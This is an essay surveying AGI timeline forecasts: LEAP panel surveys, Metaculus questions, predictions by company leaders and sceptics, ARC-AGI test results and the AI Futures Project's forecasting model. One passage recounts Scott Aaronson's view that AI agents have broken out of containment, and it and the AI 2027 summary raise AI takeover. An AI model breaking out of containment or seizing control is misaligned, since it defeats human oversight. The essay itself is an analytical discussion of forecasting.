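An expert with the same expectations about the panel who answers 23% must think that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. An expert who trusts the panel almost completely, expecting 95% to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 2% if it doesn't, can give the same answer while believing the chance is about 23%, so readers can't tell from the published figure which of these an expert believes.

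Few panellists probably did calculations like these. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. The 23% therefore mixes answers to at least two different questions in unknown proportions.

The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may not agree on which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could never be scored, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that several pieces of evidence support each of its main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but points out that this was the question closest to what most readers want to know. titotal proposes asking outright for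 the probability of rapid progress, alongside a question that can be scored. This seems right, and it would have taken the panellists perhaps a minute.

Bouchard had a separate objection that rewording cannot resolve. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, so panellists who expected less had no way to say so. The scenarios also tie progress in software to progress in robotics, so none of them matches a world with brilliant software and clumsy robots well.

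The 2026 AGI question was an improvement because panellists were asked for the probability of a majority instead of the size of a vote. They still had to forecast their colleagues' verdict as well as the technology. The vote is also hypothetical for most of the century, because the institute has promised only three years of surveys.

### How views have moved

LEAP did not ask for an AGI date in its first wave, so it cannot show whether 2050 is earlier than the panel would have said in 2025. It did ask the same question about AI's effect on society in the first and eighth waves, about nine months apart. Panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which each level stands for a much larger effect than the one below. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9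 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century." Most individuals changed little, though. Three-quarters ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. The average rose because slightly more people moved up than down.

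The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026, which covered disasters instead of dates. The institute announced that the next topic would be the benefits of AI. The panel's latest AGI forecasts are therefore still those from the eighth wave, which predate everything that happened in the second half of 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that the median expert had already underestimated progress on benchmarks, so these forecasts may also have been too cautious when the panel made them.

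### What the panel thinks is missing

The eighth wave included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's post on the results does not give the answers, but the panel had already named obstacles in 2025. In the first wave, panellists described in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI systems. The institute grouped the replies under seven headings:

- hallucination and inaccuracy
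- shallow reasoning
- lack of long-term memory
- limited ability to generalise
- limited continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job) and limited awareness of the system's own thinking
- limited robotics
- limited ability to work with other systems

The second wave drew answers from 277 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). They forecast what share of the panel would still call each of these a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

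This partly meets the standard for a proper bottleneck claim. The list is on record, so nobody can quietly replace an obstacle that AI has overcome with a new one. But the test is again a vote, and some headings are too vague to settle any other way. Researchers can measure whether a system remembers last month's work, but "shallow reasoning" could stay on the list after almost any result, because a critic can always call the reasoning behind a success shallow.

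When the institute asked what holds back the use of AI, panellists gave different answers, including unreliability, cost, regulation, poor data and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems. These obstacles could delay AI's effects for years after AGI exists. One panellist wrote that the tasks AI can't speed up would also limit the pace of the whole economy. If world shipping grew enormously, for example, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now. The panellist thought there might be thousands of such bottlenecks, and that most would become apparent only when everything else was faster. That may be true, but nobody can test a claim about bottlenecks that no one has yet identified.

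### The Metaculus question

Metaculus users have been forecasting AGI since January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posted the question. To count, a single system must meet four conditions, which a post stored by the reference site Longterm Wiki sets out:

- It passes a very demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.
- It has general robotic ability, enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 or something equivalent.
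- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%.
- It gets at least 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

The last two conditions are written tests of the kind that language models are good at, so the model car is probably the hardest of the four. The question also requires someone to test the system and announce the result. A company with a very capable AI might not bother to have it build a model car, so the question could resolve well after a system is first able to meet all four conditions.

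In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It has since come much closer, though not in a straight line:

| When | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away |
| After GPT-4o's release in 2024 | mid-2030 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Summer or autumn 2026 | 8 November 2030 |

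The figures for February and March come from copies of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, and the latest comes from Metaculus itself, where about 1,900 people had made a forecast. After 2024 the median moved three years later and then back again, so comparing only the second row with the last would hide the change. The spread has changed more. After GPT-4o's release, the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2026 to March 2039. It now runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters have become less inclined to expect AGI either very soon or after a long wait.

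A second Metaculus question uses an easier definition, called weakly general AI. Among other things, a system must solve the maths section of a college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. When The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* appeared, the median was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before. January 2026 has passed, and the median is now September 2027. Missing a median date isn't much of a failure, but the change shows that a forecast can move later again after moving sixteen years closer in one year.

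The site's forecasts also conflict with one another. The median forecast on a third question is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first system that can pass an exam and build a model car. Medians can't strictly be added together, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, but the conflict still matters to anyone relying on a single Metaculus date.

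### Why the two dates differ

Metaculus's median is 20 years earlier than LEAP's 2050 and about 27 years earlier than the overall LEAP date of 2057. The timing of the forecasts explains little of this gap, because Metaculus's median was already in the early 2030s in March 2026, a month before LEAP's survey began.

Differences between the forecasters are a likelier cause. LEAP invited and paid its experts, while Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to forecast it. Forecasting skill seems a less likely explanation, because LEAP's superforecasters have better documented records than almost anyone, and their median year is only three years earlier than the experts'.

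The definitions matter at least as much. Metaculus requires a robot, which LEAP does not, but a system can otherwise qualify by passing a short list of tests. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale at a tolerable price and outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job, from tax law to speech therapy. A person could, without contradiction, expect AI to meet the Metaculus conditions in 2030 and LEAP's twenty years later.

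## Predictions by company leaders and by sceptics

The heads of AI companies have mostly given earlier dates than LEAP's panel. In late 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cited a misreading of LEAP's 23% figure as evidence against them. The comparison was also flawed because the rapid scenario requires very capable household robots, which most of the leaders had not predicted.

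Critics accuse company leaders of hype, and people who expect AGI soon accuse the critics of being dismissive. Some people on both sides define their terms, give reasons and make claims that could be proved wrong, while others do little more than express confidence.

### What the leaders have predicted

| Speaker | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2024 | superintelligence | possibly "in a few thousand days" |
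| Elon Musk, xAI | late 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | by the end of 2025 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | late 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | by 2030, "100%" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | early 2025 | AGI | probably before January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | in two to three years |
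| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Musk's predictions come closest to pure hype. He called the first one increasingly likely rather than certain, but didn't define "smarter" or give an argument. In giving a 100% chance by 2030, he ignored possible delays from a war, a financial crisis or an idea that fails. When the first date passed, AI was far better than most people at mathematics but still poor at organising an event. In January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026 or 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said only that superintelligence is "in sight", without giving a date that could be missed.

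Altman's best-known claim, made in January 2025, is that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, counts this claim among the causes of that winter's excitement. OpenAI's charter sets a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Altman published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether the confidence was justified. Altman's September 2024 remark about superintelligence in "a few thousand days", which Scientific American quotes, is vaguer than it sounds. If "a few" means two to four, the period ends somewhere between spring 2030 and autumn 2035.

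Amodei has described the milestone in the most detail. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) avoids the term AGI and describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone on computer tasks for days or weeks, runs as millions of copies, and does not need a body. Amodei wrote that this could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and argued for the early date mainly by extrapolating from recent progress. Models had gone from roughly school level to undergraduate level to doctoral level in successive years, and Amodei saw fewer and fewer reasons for that to stop. Reports of Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2025 differ slightly. Gizmodo quotes "2026 or 2027", while Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* gives "two to three years", which runs into January 2028, so the forecast has not yet failed on either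 version.

Hassabis's October 2026 forecast for AGI centres on about the same date as his forecast 21 months earlier, although newspapers presented it as a sharp acceleration. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June his forecast was three to five years, give or take one, and in October it was two to three. But according to Wiblin, he had already said three to five years in early 2025. In calendar years, the forecast went from 2028–2030 to roughly 2029–2031, and then to late 2028–late 2029. Kanchwala adds that outlets disagree about what Hassabis said in between, so even this path is uncertain.

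The reasons given for the October change are weak. 澎湃新闻 points to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company Hassabis also runs, which planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. But a specialised system that predicts how molecules bind provides little evidence about general intelligence. Hassabis is more convincing about what today's models lack. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) reports that AGI, unlike today's models, would reason consistently and propose original ideas. Hassabis has also proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A pass would be hard to explain away, but a failure would show much less, because there is far less text from before 1911 to train on and almost every human would fail too.

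Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is the only one of the five whose latest forecast is a probability. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports it as provisional. By "Minimal AGI" Legg means an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, but not necessarily exceptional feats such as Einstein's. Legg held nearly the same view in December 2011, when a blog post of his gave human-level AI a skewed probability distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. The post predates ChatGPT, Google's purchase of DeepMind, and the time when anyone could raise billions of dollars by promising AGI.

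### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

The main reason to discount leaders' forecasts is financial. Wiblin expects that by about 2032 a single new model could cost $1 trillion or more to train, and that investors will hesitate to pay unless they are convinced AI will replace human labour on a huge scale. A chief executive who forecast AGI for 2060 would struggle to raise that much. Leaders also face few consequences for missing a date, as Musk's career shows. And people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to found these companies.

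All of this is plausible, so leaders would probably say "soon" whether or not it was true. That makes their predictions weak evidence, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Not everyone in the debate has an interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products, has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Several sceptics also have companies, research programmes or reputations that depend on the failure of the mainstream approach.

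The usual reply is that company leaders see systems months before anyone else does. This early access should help most with predictions about the next few months. The record fits that, since Todd finds that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Early access helps much less with a forecast for 2029, because nobody has seen the systems that will exist then.

Anthropic's survey of its own staff and the public gives some idea of what inside knowledge consists of. In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, asking about AI's present abilities as well as the Nobel-level discoveries on which the two groups differed sharply. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the groups rated AI's present abilities similarly but differed about the future. On average, employed adults thought AI would be able to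 do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while staff thought 75%.

If secret models were the main reason for the gap, one might expect staff to also rate today's AI more highly, unless they answered only about products on sale. Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. The two groups reasoned about unemployment in nearly the same way. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theories of the economy. Anyone who uses the released models heavily can get some of that experience, though it comes more easily to people whose work is mostly code.

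Even the public's answers imply growth of about twice the usual American rate. That is hardly dismissal.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Critics often confuse the claim that current methods lack some ability with the very different claim that AI is useless. Wiblin says a popular story among journalists and academics in late 2025 was that GPT-5 was a failure, progress had more or less stopped, AI made nobody more productive, and its makers might soon go bankrupt. Wiblin thinks this is clearly wrong. Parts of it would also be weak evidence against AGI even if they were true, since a company can go bankrupt selling a technology that works, as many railway companies did.

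In the same months, people inside the industry had a narrower worry. They had hoped that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in mathematics and code would also make models good at tasks like booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. This is a claim about a specific bottleneck, and anyone can test it again with each new model.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model never corrects the error, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

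The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that errors are permanent. Reasoning models go back and fix their mistakes. Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of their improvement to longer thinking, which by LeCun's formula should have made them worse.

LeCun's other main argument is that text is too limited a source of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at LeCun's estimate of two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child has learned how objects behave from what it has seen. LeCun concludes that AI needs an internal world model that learns from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions, and that the AI can then use for planning.

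The comparison shows that children learn differently from language models. Whether text is insufficient is a separate question, and LeCun has been badly wrong about it at least once. In 2022 he said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering that question correctly. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years almost nobody would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. That prediction is still open, and the late end of its range is January 2030. He has also said that human-level AI could arrive within about a decade if the alternative works, which many AI researchers would call early.

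The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related case since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on others, and that larger networks with more data cover more cases but keep this weakness. In his view, reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, as algebra does, so AGI will have to combine these with neural networks. Marcus applied this argument to language models in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning has kept improving since then, contrary to the title, but his claim about hybrids has held up better because models now routinely write and run programs as part of their reasoning.

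Marcus has also written down tests, which few critics do. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 no AI would manage three of five tasks, which included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check. Musk didn't accept. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI could do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One of the ten is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

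Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to language models from the opposite direction. Marcus wants more built-in structure, while Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods which learn by using more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps:

- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the world.
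- A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which isn't a goal about the world.
- Without such a goal, no outcome counts as right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from once people are using it.
- Systems that learn continually from their own experience will therefore overtake it.

The second step is weaker than it was, because reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards gives a model a goal and marks its attempts right or wrong, at least during training and in subjects like mathematics. The third step still largely holds, because most models don't learn anything lasting from their work for users. Sutton's argument is about which method will work, so it doesn't commit him to a late date.

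### Chollet's tests

François Chollet has turned a similar criticism into a series of tests. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A developer can make a system good at any particular task with enough training data, so high scores on familiar tasks aren't a sign of intelligence. Chollet thinks language models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Making them larger should therefore give them more skills but not the ability to handle something new, and they should fail at puzzles that are easy for people but unlike anything in that data.

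ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of such puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes AI systems' progress on them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next four years, language models grew enormously but hardly improved on the puzzles. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made rapid progress.

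Chollet's claim about size alone has held up, since models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. His larger conclusion now looks wrong. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 charge that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into language models, but within months of that remark OpenAI had built o3 on top of a language model.

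The foundation later argued that reasoning models work only where the underlying model already contains knowledge of the subject and its answers can be checked exactly. It also suspects that developers' training data contain many ARC-style puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colours, although the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

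ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, acts with a few keys or a click, and gets no instructions and is not told the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only those that at least two of them finished. Official scoring uses private games, which are deliberately harder than the public ones and different in kind.

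The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap just above the human standard. The AI scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the human, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

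At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A harsh formula isn't enough to explain such a low figure. An AI that finished only the easy first level of every game, and took three and a half times as many actions as a person to do it, would have scored slightly more. By the autumn, results on ARC Prize's list looked like this:

| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
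| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the games measure something the puzzles don't. Both models solve most of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but can do almost nothing in the games.

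GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% only with software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The previous version of Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long.

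OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched that version by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the claim rested on the higher score, which was achieved with a harness, the software around a model. The foundation had warned against such scores in the spring. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that the researchers had supplied much of the intelligence.

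That objection has less force here. According to ARC Prize, the adapted setup gives the model no advice about the games, only its own earlier thoughts, which a human player also keeps. Results at different effort levels also suggest that memory explains the gap between the setups. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, possibly because more reasoning made up for what it had lost since the last move. On the adapted setup, it scored over 98% at both levels. Still, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed memory among the abilities the new test would require. The standard score is the better measure of what the model does with only its own notes, while the adapted score better reflects what OpenAI can deliver as a product.

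On either figure, the best models took about eight months to go from failing at unfamiliar games to playing them well. An AI would score 70.3% if it finished every level of every game with about 19% more actions than a good human player. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. That looks like a language model building a world model of a very small world, and Marcus could fairly point out that this world model consists of symbols.

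The scores have three limits. First, outsiders can't tell how many similar games the developers had generated for training, and private test games only partly guard against that. Second, a model may get the right answer without learning a skill it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can apply its rule to close variations. Third, learning within a game isn't the kind of continual learning that matters at work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses that term for carrying a lesson from one level to the next, but a model that has finished the game doesn't become lastingly better at anything. Supporting Brockman's slogan would take much more than these scores. Bauschard (2026) observes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the public evidence didn't show AI outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's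 own definition of AGI requires.

The foundation calls the gap it measures a moving target and says it will need new tests as AI improves. Chollet gave the series an end point in December 2024, when he said AGI will have arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That condition, and the foundation's publication of scores that count against its earlier claims, suggest that it isn't adding tests just to avoid being proved wrong. Readers can hold the foundation to Chollet's condition, and have reason to be wary if the next test is no longer easy for people.

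### Sceptics who changed their minds

Chollet, the best-known critic of the language-model approach, was among the first to shorten his forecast. By August 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because reasoning models had shown some ability to adapt to new problems. He thus expected AGI around 2030, within two years of Altman's date.

In March 2025, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt started a thread mocking inflated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet. Litt gave three-to-one odds that AI would not be able, by 2030, to produce on its own a paper as good as the best few published in 2025, at a cost comparable to a human expert's. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the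 deadline.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a change of view that took twenty years. He recalls that many in the field used to say they would worry about AI taking over once agents broke out of containment and solved problems on the Millennium Prize list. Aaronson now considers those conditions met and worries about AI taking over. The essay is scathing about people who responded to each advance by saying that nobody had ever doubted it, then named a new achievement that would really change their minds.

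That criticism doesn't apply to LeCun or Sutton in the same way, because they made claims about which method will succeed, and no single achievement by a language model could settle that. Aaronson and Litt had named specific results in advance. Neither gave a date for AGI when those results were achieved, and someone can give up one reason for expecting AI to stall while keeping others.

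## The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, unlike most people who publish a date for AGI, also publishes a calculation that others can rerun. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he wrote in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the publication date could mistake it for a slightly muddled history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the project to write a sequel.

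The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It describes a company whose AI takes over coding, then research, and becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. It has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows down. The story follows one of many possible paths. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their forecasts on their own judgement and on a model, which they rebuilt in December 2025.

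### The milestones

The authors mostly avoid the term AGI because people define it so differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, including these:

- An Automated Coder, working alone on 5% of an AI company's computing power, gets as much done as all the company's human coders would without AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the company's best human researcher at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
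- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. When the authors give a date for AGI, they mean this milestone.

The model calculates TED-AI only roughly, because it tracks skill at AI research and has to translate that into skill at everything else.

### From a trend to a date

The original version of the model starts from METR's time horizon. It uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds four times in five. The forecaster guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need and counts the doublings required to get there. If the current horizon is *h*, the required one is *H* and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

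*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times as long, which takes about 9.3 doublings, or 37 months at four months each and 65 months at seven. Other requirements give other dates, counting from April 2026:

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
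|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.7 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One working year | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | December 2029 | August 2032 |
| A hundred working years | 16.0 | August 2031 | August 2035 |

Kokotajlo has asked whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years, so the table covers a range he takes seriously. In April 2026, he cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

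The AI Futures Project also thinks that the doublings should get faster. On the natural reading, a ten-hour horizon means that a person is the better choice for coding tasks much longer than ten hours, and the AI is the better choice for much shorter ones. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. So if such an AI will ever exist, the curve must bend upwards at some point. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the curve is bending now, or how sharply it will bend.

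Small differences in the bend can move the forecast by years. If every doubling takes four months, a one-year horizon is 37 months away. If each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the last, a one-year horizon is 25 months away, and any horizon, even a hundred years, is less than 40 months away. If each takes 10% more time instead, the one-year horizon is 57 months away. In Thomas Kwa's tests, changing this setting could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

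Two more adjustments pull in opposite directions. Growth in chips, staff and investment will probably slow, which delays the date. AI will also speed up the research that produces better AI, which brings the date forward. The 2025 version of the model exaggerated this second effect because it implicitly assumed that software would not get harder to improve. Kwa's simpler model for METR shows why that matters. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *R* is the amount of research, the growth rate of *S* is

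*R* / *S*^β

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI doubles *R*, growth doubles at first. With β at 0.5 and nothing else changing, growth is back at its old rate once software has become four times as efficient.

Rebuilding the model moved its forecast for a milestone close to the Automated Coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using the median settings of Eli Lifland, a superforecaster and one of the scenario's authors. A smaller boost from AI research accounts for about two of the five years, partly because the old version had a bug. New estimates of the horizon trend, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments use account for about a year each.

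Once coding is automated, the horizon no longer affects the results, and research taste matters most. The speed of progress then depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments, which Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ege Erdil disagree about. It also depends on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, roughly as in *AI 2027*, five doublings take 17 months. If each later one instead takes 1.2 times as long, the rebuilt model's middle case when only taste improves, they take 45 months. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations.

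The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so it adjusts the results by hand. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, largely to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

### Problems with the time horizon

A date calculated this way inherits the weaknesses of the time horizon. METR warns that its tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them cleaner than most real work. METR also times skilled people who are new to the codebase, while an Automated Coder has to replace engineers who already know it. If those engineers are five times as fast, a ten-hour horizon corresponds to only two hours of their work. METR's headline figure also allows the AI to fail half the time. The AI Futures Project's 80% success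 threshold is a better standard for replacing staff, but it still allows one failure in five.

Kokotajlo also lists some technical faults. The people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, so their times aren't quite comparable with those for the short tasks. Because METR fits a simple S-shaped curve to each model's results, a model that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. He guesses that neither fault matters much in practice.

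A more serious problem is that the best models are becoming too capable for the test to measure well. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists horizons at 50% success of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its score depends on the few longest ones, so a handful of results can change it a lot. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to pay people to complete them. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when people would most want to know whether they were growing steadily or shooting upwards. A November 2026 capability update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI's research abilities in its title as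 "getting harder to measure".

Forecasters also disagree about what the recent trend means. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten each year, compared with 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo favoured the explanation that the trend had sped up because companies had suddenly put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. They could keep increasing that share only until it took up most of their training budget, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which fits his explanation. But the horizon kept growing at the faster rate into the spring.

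### Coding speed as an alternative

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to prefer a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model sets the threshold at 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. In the horizon method, going from the lowest requirement in the table to the highest adds 41 months, even at the faster pace.

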